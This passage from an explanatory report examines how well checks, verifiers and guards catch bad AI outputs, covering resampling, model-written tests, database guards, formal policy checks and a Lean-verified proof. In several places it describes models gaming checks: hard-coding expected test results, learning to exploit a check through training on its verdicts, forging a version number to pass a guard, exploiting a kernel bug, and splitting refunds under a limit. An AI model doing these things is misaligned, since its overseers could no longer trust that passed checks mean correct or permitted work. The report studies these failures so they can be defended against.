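where *s* = *b f* + (1 − *b*) *t* is the chance that a single draw passes. More draws raise only the second factor, the chance that anything passes at all. With 99% bad proposals and the first check in the table, one attempt returns a good output 1% of the time, a bad one 5% of the time and nothing otherwise. Fifty attempts return a good output 16% of the time and a bad one 79% of the time.

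### Resampling with imperfect checks

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by sampling repeatedly until its output passed a check. The check was the original tests for two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The researchers then ran the accepted programs on much larger sets of tests. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. An accepted program also turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

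The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. In many cases, a weaker model would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts.

The share of wrong programs also rose with the number of attempts, although it should stay constant under the formula. The formula applies to requests of equal difficulty, but a benchmark mixes easy and hard ones. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with 20% of proposals bad, and half are hard, with 99% bad. If *f* is 5% and *t* is 100%, 7% of accepted outputs are bad after a single attempt, because few outputs for hard requests pass. With up to 50 attempts per request, nearly every hard request also gets an accepted output, and 41% of all accepted outputs are bad.

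*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in maths. Human experts re-examined solutions that had passed an automatic check and judged 28% of them wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. The better of two language-model judges marked only 12%, 18% and 24% wrong, so a developer relying on it would have greatly underestimated the false acceptance rate.

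A low retry limit reduces this problem. Suppose a correct output is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −*c*, and returning nothing is worth 0. If a share *w* of accepted outputs is wrong, accepting an output is better on average than returning nothing only if *w* is below 1 / (1 + *c*). When an error does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, *w* must be below 20%. Stroebl and colleagues found that at this ratio the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they plotted, even without counting the computation used. When errors were harmful enough, the best number was zero.

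### Better models make less obvious mistakes

A developer can't measure *f* once and assume it will stay the same. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but they measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which fell as models improved.

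Both findings can be true. If a weak model is wrong 90% of the time and 1.5% of its errors pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and 31% of its errors pass, only about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model's accepted programs are still more reliable, but by less than the difference in accuracy suggests.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 language models as judges of answers in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. They too found that errors by stronger generators were harder to detect. The judges also rejected correct answers more often on harder problems, so a hard request can both raise *b* and lower *t*.

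If the check gives a score, the developer can adjust the pass mark. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to compare the wrong answers of a large and a small Llama model. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed the large model's errors more often than the small model's. When each Llama model had its own pass mark, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did. Pass-or-fail tests have no pass mark to adjust, so the developer has to write more tests.

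Adding judges helps only if it lowers the ratio of *f* to *t*. On MATH-500 maths problems, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised *f* from 50.7% to 53.4% and *t* from 93.1% to 95.5%, which raised the ratio slightly. On GPQA science questions, the same change cut *f* by a quarter and raised *t* by 7%. The extra calls increased the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points.

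### When the model writes its own tests

Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, also tested a version of the generate-and-check loop in which a language model writes the check. The model first wrote tests from a description of the task, and the software checked only that these tests were valid Python. The same model then had to write a program that passed them, with a retry limit of 3.

Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted six tasks 50 times each. The table compares the results with those from the single-step experiment, in which Thompson supplied the tests.

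| Model size | LRU cache, supplied tests | LRU cache, own tests | Password, supplied tests | Password, own tests | All six tasks, own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 100% | 66% | No valid data | 14% | 70% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 57% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 4% | 100% | 0% | 36% |

Thompson examined the failed runs on the password task and found that many of the tests were wrong. For example, when a password broke several rules, a test might expect the error messages in the wrong order, so a correct program would fail. In the formula, the flawed tests pushed *t* towards zero.

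Retrying couldn't fix this, because the software had already accepted the tests and every new attempt had to satisfy them. The error messages could even lead the model away from a correct program towards one that reproduced the test's mistake. The two smaller models used all their attempts in every run on this task.

Flawed tests may not explain the whole drop. Thompson describes the two-step password task as matching exact error messages, while the single-step version required arithmetic with prime numbers, so the tasks may have differed. The success rates may also be too high, because they seem to count programs that passed the model's own tests, and a test can be too lenient as well as wrong.

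Thompson proposes having a person review the tests before the model starts on the program. The software supports this, but Thompson left it out to measure the failure, so the experiment doesn't show how much a review would help. A reviewer would have to notice details such as the order of two error messages, which is easier in a list of ten tests than in one of several hundred. The developer can also supply a few trusted tests, so that the check doesn't rely entirely on tests the model wrote.

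### Rules that leave something out

A rule can be correct in everything it covers and still miss a danger. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), Zheng, Long and colleagues tested this with 16 operations on computer systems, such as deleting a file or putting a new set of data into use. Each operation had a list of conditions that had to hold when the database made the change, and a guard enforced them. The guard let through no unsafe change in 3,520 scripted decisions covered by these conditions, but when the researchers tried five dangers that the conditions did not mention, it let all five through.

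Checks can also fail when part of a rule is missing. In a simulation using proposals from the small model Qwen3-4B, the complete guard allowed no unsafe changes. Removing the condition on company policy led to unsafe changes in 8.3% of all decisions, and removing the condition that prevented the same action from happening twice led to them in 4.2%.

A developer can use a cruder rule that needs no list of dangers, such as blocking the action if anything has changed since the agent last looked, but such rules also block many safe actions. When a harmless change had left an action safe, a guard that blocked after any change stopped the action every time, and one that blocked only after changes to the relevant record stopped it 80% of the time. Because both guards react only to changes, neither would detect a danger that was there from the start.

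Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warns of the same gap in its service for comparing a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. Its documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service may find this statement valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. Developers can look for such gaps by writing test cases that a sensible person would reject, but they can only test for loopholes they have thought of.

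### From written policy to logic

Companies usually write their policies in ordinary language, but a solver needs logical rules. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks use language models to translate a policy document into rules, which the customer can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and the answer too. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules.

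*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* illustrates the value of using a solver with an example about a park's admission prices. A visitor over 65 has $35.40 and asks whether that is enough in the low season. The chatbot says no. Admission costs $35.75 without credits, but the visitor could get in for $35.34 by first buying some of the discounted credits the park sells. The solver found this possibility, while two Claude models judged the chatbot's answer correct.

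The solver's reasoning is exact, but it depends on the translation. If the translation turns "over 65" into "65 or over", the solver will draw valid conclusions from the wrong rule.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" when the service launched. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% figure in June.

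The closest figure in the paper by An and colleagues is a "soundness" of 99.4%. They define soundness as 1 minus the share of all decisions in which the service wrongly accepts an answer, so a check that rejected every answer would score 100%. The table gives more informative figures from the same test, which used 1,689 answers, about two-thirds of them correct.

| Check | Correct answers accepted (*t*) | Wrong answers accepted (*f*) | Accepted answers that were wrong |
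|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations must agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| AWS, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% | 7.3% |

In its strictest setting, the service accepted 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong, and rejected 85% of the correct answers. The Claude judge accepted nearly four times as many correct answers, and its accepted answers were wrong only slightly more often. With so few errors, the difference in error rates could be due to chance.

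By the same formula, if a worse chatbot got 80% of its answers wrong and the service kept the same *f* and *t*, about 32% of the accepted answers would be wrong. They would still carry the same "valid" label.

There is little evidence from outside AWS. tecRacer's *The cure?* (2025), an informal test by a consultancy, asked the service the same questions more than once and got different results. A retry loop needs a consistent check, so such variation would weaken the loop.

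Translating descriptions into a formal language is a wider weakness of formal checks. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which language models translated descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 25 to 34% of the translations had the right meaning. They identify specification as the main bottleneck in making agents safe.

To catch translation mistakes, An and colleagues have several language models translate the same text, and the solver tests whether the versions agree. This check misses any mistake that all the models make. In the table, requiring three to agree lowered the share of wrong answers among those accepted from 7.8% to 5.6%, but it also nearly halved the number of correct answers accepted.

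In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose translating the logic back into words and then into logic again. If the two logical versions differ, something went wrong in translation. If they match, the translation may be faithful, but both versions could be missing an exception that the first translation left out.

AWS recommends testing the rules separately from the translation of questions and answers, which at least helps to locate a fault. It also relies on experts to review the rules, which people find hard without help. In a user study in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), people reviewed changes to formal rules about who may use which parts of a computer system. On the hardest part of the task, they were right 39% of the time without help and 93% of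 the time with a tool that described in readable form what each policy allowed. A human check is therefore much more useful if the reviewer can see what a rule does as well as how it is written.

### Outputs made to fit the check

A model can also produce outputs that satisfy the check but not its purpose. Suppose a program fails a test, and the error message gives the input and the expected result. In the next attempt, the model could add a line that returns that result for that input without fixing the fault. The program would pass the test but could still be wrong for other inputs.

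Training can strengthen this tendency. Thompson suggests using the check's verdicts as rewards, +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and training the generator on the outputs that pass, so that it needs fewer retries. But Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained on the verdicts of an imperfect check may learn to exploit the check's weaknesses. Such training could raise *f* while reducing rejections, and the developer would see only the drop in rejections.

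Rao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that false acceptances can contaminate training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of accepted and rejected maths solutions. When the pairs came from two attempts per problem, the model's average score on five tests rose from 17.9 to 21.7. When they came from 16 attempts, it rose only to 20.7, although there were three times as many pairs. Rao and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to lucky guesses, solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The difference is small, and they say that training on solutions the model rarely finds may also pull it too far from its usual behaviour. The result does not suggest that the model learned to get faulty solutions past the check.

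The usual defence is to keep part of the check away from the generator. Stroebl and colleagues could count the false acceptances only because the larger sets of tests were not used to choose the programs. A developer can keep some tests out of the prompts and the training data, then compare the model's pass rates on the tests it has and hasn't seen. If it does much better on the tests it has seen, it is probably fitting them. An agent should also be unable to edit its tests, as in Mandl and colleagues' IBAN example.

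A check can fail when it relies on facts that the generator supplies. In one version of Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the guard compared a record's current version number with the number that the model had written in its request. It let through unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions, because models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had been given, and that number could happen to match the changed record. When the guard used the number that the software had recorded instead, it let through no unsafe changes. The models wrote the wrong numbers by mistake, but a model could also bypass the guard deliberately by writing a number that matched.

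### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A check applied to one action at a time can accept every step of a harmful sequence. If an agent may refund up to $100 without approval, it can make ten refunds of $90 to the same customer. Each refund is under the limit, but the total is $900, nine times what the shop meant to allow.

Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of existing run-time monitors cover only single steps or short sequences. They rank ensuring safety over whole plans among the most important open problems. They also rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, because each rests on one or two studies.

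Rules can cover the whole history of actions rather than each action separately, as AGENT-C's do for the order of tool calls. For example, a rule could limit the total refunded to one customer in a month. This works for combinations that someone has foreseen, if the record is complete. If ten agents each refund the same customer once and keep separate records, the total can exceed the limit without any agent detecting it.

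The facts can also change between approval and action, as when a colleague cancels an order just before the refund. Zheng and colleagues recreated this in a real database. When the software checked the conditions first and made the change in a separate step, 45.5% of the changes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When it tested the conditions as part of the change, no changes were unsafe. An agent that works with several outside services can rarely use this fix.

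### Delay, cost and abstention

Checks vary widely in how long they take. In Zheng and colleagues' database, testing the conditions as part of a change took a median of 0.19 milliseconds. A language-model judge has to read the output and write a verdict, which can take as long as producing the output did. According to Thompson, a loop that doubles the computation is acceptable for writing software but may be too slow for applications that must respond within milliseconds.

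Chatbots usually display an answer as they generate it, but the AWS service can check only complete responses, so the user has to wait for the whole answer and then for the check. AWS charges for every check, whatever the result, and suggests storing the results for recurring questions.

Checking also leaves less of a fixed budget for generating answers. Iyengar compared ways of dividing such a budget between new answers and judge calls. Using nine judge calls per answer scored 1.7 percentage points below the best division on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Using one call was almost as good as the best division on MATH-500 but 2.6 points below it on GPQA. No fixed rule worked everywhere, so Iyengar recommends measuring the generator and the check on a small set of tasks with known answers, then calculating the division from those measurements. On new tasks, this method came within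 0.1 points of the best division in both tests.

A check can make a system less useful when there is no second attempt. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, an agent repaired 32.5% without a check. When a language-model judge had to be at least 50% confident in a repair to accept it, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs. These figures count no repair as a failure, the same as a wrong repair. A company that prefers no repair to a wrong one might still want the judge.

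The AWS service reports its findings but doesn't block anything, so the developer's own software has to decide whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information. In An and colleagues' test, a chatbot that sent only the answers marked valid would have withheld most of its correct answers, but sending the rest as well would have removed the check's protection.

Time limits also affect how capable a check can be. *AdaGuard* (2026), which judges whether text complies with a policy, uses small language models because guards in commercial use have to respond quickly. It is also trained to reason at length only when a case needs it, which cut the text it generated by about a third. But no filter much weaker than the model it guards can catch everything. Some harms cannot be found by inspecting the output, however capable the check. Consensus sampling is one possible response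 to these.

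## Can checks give reliability that training cannot?

Training largely determines which outputs a model proposes, and a check then filters them. Safety training changes the model's weights to make bad outputs less likely, but Thompson thinks this is the wrong approach to safety.

### What safety training does to the probabilities

Most companies that build chatbots use some form of learning from human feedback. People mark the better of two outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The company then adjusts the language model's weights to raise the reward model's scores for its outputs, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

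Companies can also train models on written principles. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. According to its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

In the ideal case, the effect of rewards on a model's outputs follows a simple formula. If *r*(*y*) is the reward for output *y* and *β* (beta) is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of training is

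*p*\*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*) / *Z*

where *p* is the original model's distribution and *Z* makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive a version of this formula for rewards that software can verify, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

In the toy case, the unsafe output *a* had probability 0.5, and the safe outputs *b* and *c* had 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a safe output and 0 for an unsafe one. With *β* = 1, the probability of *a* falls to 27%. With *β* = 0.109, it falls to about 1 in 10,000. In both cases, *b* remains 1.5 times as likely as *c*. As *β* shrinks, ideal safety training therefore approaches the conditional distribution that checking and retrying produces, but never reaches it, because the exponential makes *a* rarer but never impossible.

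Developers often set *β* so low that the formula would leave practically no bad outputs. Cho and colleagues used 0.001 or less in their training runs. Real training falls short of the formula because the model learns only from the outputs sampled during training. When a bad output appears only once in 10,000 draws, a run that samples 100,000 outputs will contain about ten of them, too few to change the weights much further. Users also send requests unlike any in the training data. Nazeri and colleagues accept that such training makes harmful outputs much rarer, but point out that it can't guarantee their absence.

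A small probability matters when many people use a model. If one call in 10,000 produces a bad output, a million calls produce about 100. An agent that makes 100 calls per task would produce at least one bad output in about 1% of its tasks.

### Does safety training damage the model?

Thompson argues that a model that samples from a probability distribution can't be made categorically safe, so a deterministic layer has to enforce the limits. The calculation above supports this. Thompson also argues that constraining the randomness in the weights would "risk lobotomizing the very capability we seek to exploit", but offers no experiment to support that claim. The tests in the paper compared ways of using a model, but didn't compare the same model before and after safety training.

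The formula suggests that safety training need not reduce variety when the reward model scores good outputs equally, since the ratio of *b* to *c* stayed the same. But a reward model usually ranks the good outputs too. If it scores *b* at 1 and *c* at 0.9, and *β* is 0.1, *b* becomes about four times as likely as *c*. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar loss of variety. Models trained on human feedback handled unfamiliar requests better than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, but their outputs were much less varied. The feedback in that study concerned general quality, so the loss can't be attributed to safety training in particular.

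There is also some evidence that safety training reduces ability. Huang and colleagues reported in *Safety Tax* (2025) that reasoning models became less accurate after it. In *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), Entesari and Fazlyab report figures that seem consistent with this. They fine-tuned three models on 5,000 answers labelled safe, then measured accuracy on school maths problems and the share of 700 harmful requests that led to a harmful answer.

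| Model | Maths before | Maths after | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 28.0% | 17.0% | 43.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 38.0% | 25.0% | 43.4% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.5% | 17.5% | 55.3% | 78.6% |

Two of the three models became more harmful, so these figures mostly show the side effects of safety training that failed. The models' developers had already trained them to follow instructions, and further training to copy answers may have undone some of that. The maths scores also look too low. Meta reported about 84% for this Llama model on the same test, and the experiment's 256-token limit may have cut off many answers before they reached the solution.

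Cho and colleagues studied the opposite effect, whether training a model to reason better makes it less safe. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, using five collections of harmful requests. On average, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers by 25 percentage points, while training on verifiable rewards lowered it by 3. Four versions of the same 32-billion-parameter model gave these results on the largest collection, which has 1,000 requests.

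| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 9.9% |
| Trained on verifiable maths rewards | 15.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, OpenThinker | 27.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, s1.1 | 50.3% |

Training on verifiable rewards reduced safety far less than copying did, but the rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is too large to be chance. Of the six models trained this way, four became at least slightly more harmful on this collection. The average fell because the other two started from a maths model that had already answered 63% of the requests harmfully and so had little safety to lose.

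The paper also proves that safety stays the same if an output's chance of earning the reward is statistically independent of its chance of being safe. On a harmful request, a maths reward is zero whatever the model writes, so the formula does not change the output probabilities. But a model uses the same weights for every request, and training on maths can shift its answers to other requests. The formula does not account for this shift, so its size has to be measured.

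Thompson's second claim is therefore too broad. Some training methods reduce variety or ability, but how much they do so depends heavily on the method. None of this evidence suggests that safety and ability must always trade off. The experiments also used models much weaker than today's best.

### What a constraint outside the model adds

Fine-tuning can undo safety training, but a system-level constraint still applies because it isn't in the weights. Entesari and Fazlyab also fine-tuned their models on data that was half harmful, and the share of harmful answers from Qwen-3.5-4B rose from 35% to between 55% and 64%, depending on the task it was learning. A rule that refunds may go only to the original card would still hold after such a change. AGENT-C's proof, for example, requires no assumptions about the model.

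People can also read a rule to see what it will refuse, which nobody can do with a model's weights. Thompson's software only adds to its archive of rejected outputs and links each version to the one it came from, so an auditor could notice an entry inserted later.

A company can change the rule a check enforces without retraining the model. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, stress how much this matters to small companies, which often use a model through a provider's interface and can't alter its weights. Otherwise, they would have to wait for the provider to change the model when a new law or use required it.

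Their own system chooses among several candidate answers, one of which is a safe refusal. It scores each candidate for helpfulness and risk, subtracts the refusal's scores, and uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the most helpful candidate or random mixture of candidates within a risk limit. If no candidate fits, it returns the refusal. Using the same risk scores, this method returned 81 more answers that people judged safe than the best simple cut-off did. But the limit applies to the mixture as a whole, so it can be looser than a limit on each answer.

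By default, the scores come from asking the same model whether its answer is harmful. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh treat these scores as noisy, with reason. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that safety training made two reasoning models produce fewer harmful answers without making them better at recognising such answers. One stayed close to random guessing, and the other got steadily worse. The study treated another model's verdicts as correct, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been that model's. Still, the scores can be poor even when the optimisation is exact. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's design does let a developer use a different judge.

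A check in the software around a model protects only people who use the model through that software. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the check. The effects of safety training are stored in the weights, so a downloaded copy keeps them unless someone removes them by fine-tuning, whether deliberately or through carelessness.

### What training covers

Training can influence behaviour that nobody has written a rule for. A shop's rules may determine who gets a refund, but they won't cover whether the agent is patient with a confused customer or admits that it isn't sure. A model can learn this behaviour from examples and apply it, imperfectly, to situations its developers never considered.

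Training can also change how likely each output in the verified set is. A check that tests only a message's form and recipient cannot distinguish a clear explanation from a misleading one, so the model's probabilities determine how often each occurs. In the earlier example where *c* was unsafe but passed the check, checking and retrying raised its probability from 0.2 to 0.4. Training could lower that probability if it penalised *c* as unsafe.

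Training also reduces the share of proposals that are bad, and with any imperfect check, the share of accepted outputs that are bad depends on this. If a check accepts every good output and 5% of bad ones, then by the false-acceptance formula, 1.2% of accepted outputs are bad when 20% of proposals are bad, and 0.05% when 1% are.

Training and checking can multiply each other's effect. If a trained model produces a bad output once in 10,000 calls and a check misses 1% of those, about one bad output gets through in a million calls, compared with 100 without the check. But better models' mistakes are less obvious, and if the check missed 30% of them, about 30 would get through.

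Finally, an agent that looks for a way around a refusal is more likely to find a gap in the rules than one that stops and asks. Rules can block the workarounds that someone has foreseen. Training the agent to accept a refusal also helps with those nobody foresaw.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, checks already give a reliability that no training could. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of code and no comments. Alpöge had not mastered large parts of the argument, and a prose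 version ran past 250,000 pages.

No one had to trust Claude or read the whole proof to know that it is correct. The proof is written in Lean, a language for mathematics in which a small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed logical rules. A wrong step fails, however plausible it looks and whoever wrote it. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker took 28 minutes to check all of it. Finding the proof took from October 6 to November 16, according to Alpöge's timeline.

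The kernel checks whether the proof establishes the statement in the file, not whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers if *n* is at least 3. A version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would be found, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier than intended is more dangerous, because a proof of the easier statement would pass.

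The specification here is the theorem's statement, which people had to check. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the definition was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it before Alpöge's proof existed. Other theorems' statements are harder to check. Xena discusses a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

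A valid proof can also be of a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out how volunteers ruled out such problems within a day:

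- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Someone wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
- Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.
- The kernels worked on an inert export, so that any malicious code hidden in the files could not interfere with them.

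Sutherland's audit also found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. An extra axiom could have assumed the result.

The volunteers used several kernels because a kernel is software and can have bugs. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some mathematicians began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but wrote a new kernel, con-leche, to rule out that kind of bug.

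Con-leche comes with a proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. Leonardo de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this guarantee holds only if set theory, the mathematics behind it, is consistent and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program works properly. Breitner had con-leche translated into a second programming language because a single compiler fault would probably not affect both versions.

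Claude wrote much of con-leche and its proof under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland ran the audit with Claude Code, but the result does not depend on a model checking its own work. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and kernels that other people had written also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the result would stand without con-leche.

The kernel made it unnecessary to trust the model, but training still mattered in this case because a weak model would never have produced output that the kernel accepted. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea. Anthropic trains Claude for safety, so the case is evidence against the fear that such training destroys creativity.

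Few tasks have a specification this exact. Mathematicians can agree on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and no fact about the outside world can make the proof fail. But the checks don't explain why the theorem is true, which mathematicians also want from a proof. Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument a great deal.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

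This arrangement fits Thompson's view that safety can be a property of the system. A security company may need help with an attack program, but Anthropic wouldn't want to give that help to just anyone. A single set of refusals trained into the weights would therefore serve either security companies or other users badly. Anthropic can instead use different safeguards for each group without building two models.

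Unlike Lean's kernel, safeguards of this kind are largely learned, because nobody can write an exact rule for telling whether a question about a virus comes from a student or from someone planning an attack. A trained model estimates how dangerous a request or an answer is, and the system acts on the estimate. With Fable 5, the version Anthropic released in June, the safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

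A learned safeguard has a false acceptance rate, and attackers can search for requests that it misses. Its guarantee is therefore statistical, as with training, even though it sits outside the main model. Moving safety out of the weights makes it easier to change and to adapt to different users, but safety becomes exact only if the check applies an exact rule to reliable facts.

### Guaranteed safe AI

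Some researchers want exact checks for far more than mathematics. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed that AI systems in high-stakes uses should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
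- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

Suppose an AI controls a pump that gives a patient a drug to raise blood pressure. The world model would describe how doses affect blood pressure in different patients and how uncertain those effects are. The specification might require blood pressure to stay within a set range with at least 99.99% probability. The verifier would have to show that the AI's dosing meets this requirement in every situation the world model allows. A check on the output alone could enforce a maximum dose, but it couldn't detect whether a permitted dose was dangerous for the patient at that moment.

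The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model omits an interaction with another medicine, the proof remains valid but the patient may still be harmed. Dalrymple and colleagues know this and want world models that experts can inspect and that represent their own uncertainty. Shielding, an older method in reinforcement learning, depends on a model in the same way, but on a much smaller scale.

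Andrew Dickson's central argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs apply to symbols, and that for the physical world they can at best cover rough approximations over short periods. Nobody can measure the starting state of a human body or a city in enough detail. A proof about a device also guarantees little unless someone keeps inspecting the device to check that it still matches its description. Dickson doubts that progress in AI will soon remove these obstacles.

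Part of that doubt is now out of date. AI now writes proofs millions of lines long, and it helped verify a kernel that mathematicians use. The verifier, which might have seemed the hardest of the three parts in 2024, is now the most advanced. The other objections concern the world model and the specification, and better proofs don't answer them. An AI might help write a world model, but a kernel can't test whether a model of the human body is accurate.

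Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The existing systems closest to the proposal work in narrow domains. AGENT-C can use a shop's database as its record of the facts because nearly everything its rules mention is in it. No comparable record exists for the effects of a general-purpose assistant's advice, so a developer who wants to limit those effects has to use statistical methods.

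### Putting limits into training

Other researchers try to bring the precision of a constraint into training itself. Entesari and Fazlyab start from a weakness of the usual approach, which limits the average loss of safety while a model learns a new task. They take a set of harmful requests with approved safe answers and measure *d*, the fall in each answer's log-probability since the start of fine-tuning. Suppose 90 of 100 approved answers improve, with *d* = −0.1, and ten get worse, with *d* = 0.9. The average is zero, so the model stays within a limit on the average even though those ten answers are now less than half as likely as before.

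They propose a chance constraint instead, which allows at most a share *α* of the answers to fall by more than a threshold *τ*. With their settings of *α* = 5% and *τ* = 0.1, the ten bad cases would break the limit.

Training follows slopes, and a count has none, because it jumps from one whole number to the next. So Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a smoother quantity that is never smaller. Each answer contributes

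max(1 + 10 × (*d* − 0.1), 0)

and the average contribution must not exceed 0.05. Before each training step, the software works out whether the step would push this average up too fast. If so, it makes the smallest change to the step that prevents this. The method roughly doubles the time per step. Its guarantee holds for calculations over the whole safety set, while real training uses small random batches and can overshoot.

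With these settings, the expression simplifies to max(10*d*, 0). The constraint in the main experiments therefore still limits an average: the average fall, counting gains as zero, must stay below 0.005. This improves on the usual average because gains on some answers can't offset losses on others. But it lacks the special weight on the worst cases that was part of the method's appeal.

The table shows what happened when the three models learned school maths from data that was half harmful.

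| Model | Harmful at start | Harmful, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful, constrained | Maths, ordinary fine-tuning | Maths, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The constraint kept harm almost unchanged, while the other defences in the study did so only when the model learned less maths. But the constraint protects whatever safety the model starts with, which here was very little. A model that answers 79% of harmful requests harmfully can satisfy it perfectly. The 5% is the share of approved answers that may become less likely, and it doesn't directly measure how often the model produces a harmful answer of its own.

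### Training on the verdicts of checks

Thompson suggests using a check's verdicts as rewards, which would also change the weights, despite the warning against constraining a model there. An exact check would still make the final decision, while a language model called a coach would explain each failure and give partial credit for near misses. Thompson hopes this could reduce the loop's cost from 2.1 times that of a single attempt towards 1.

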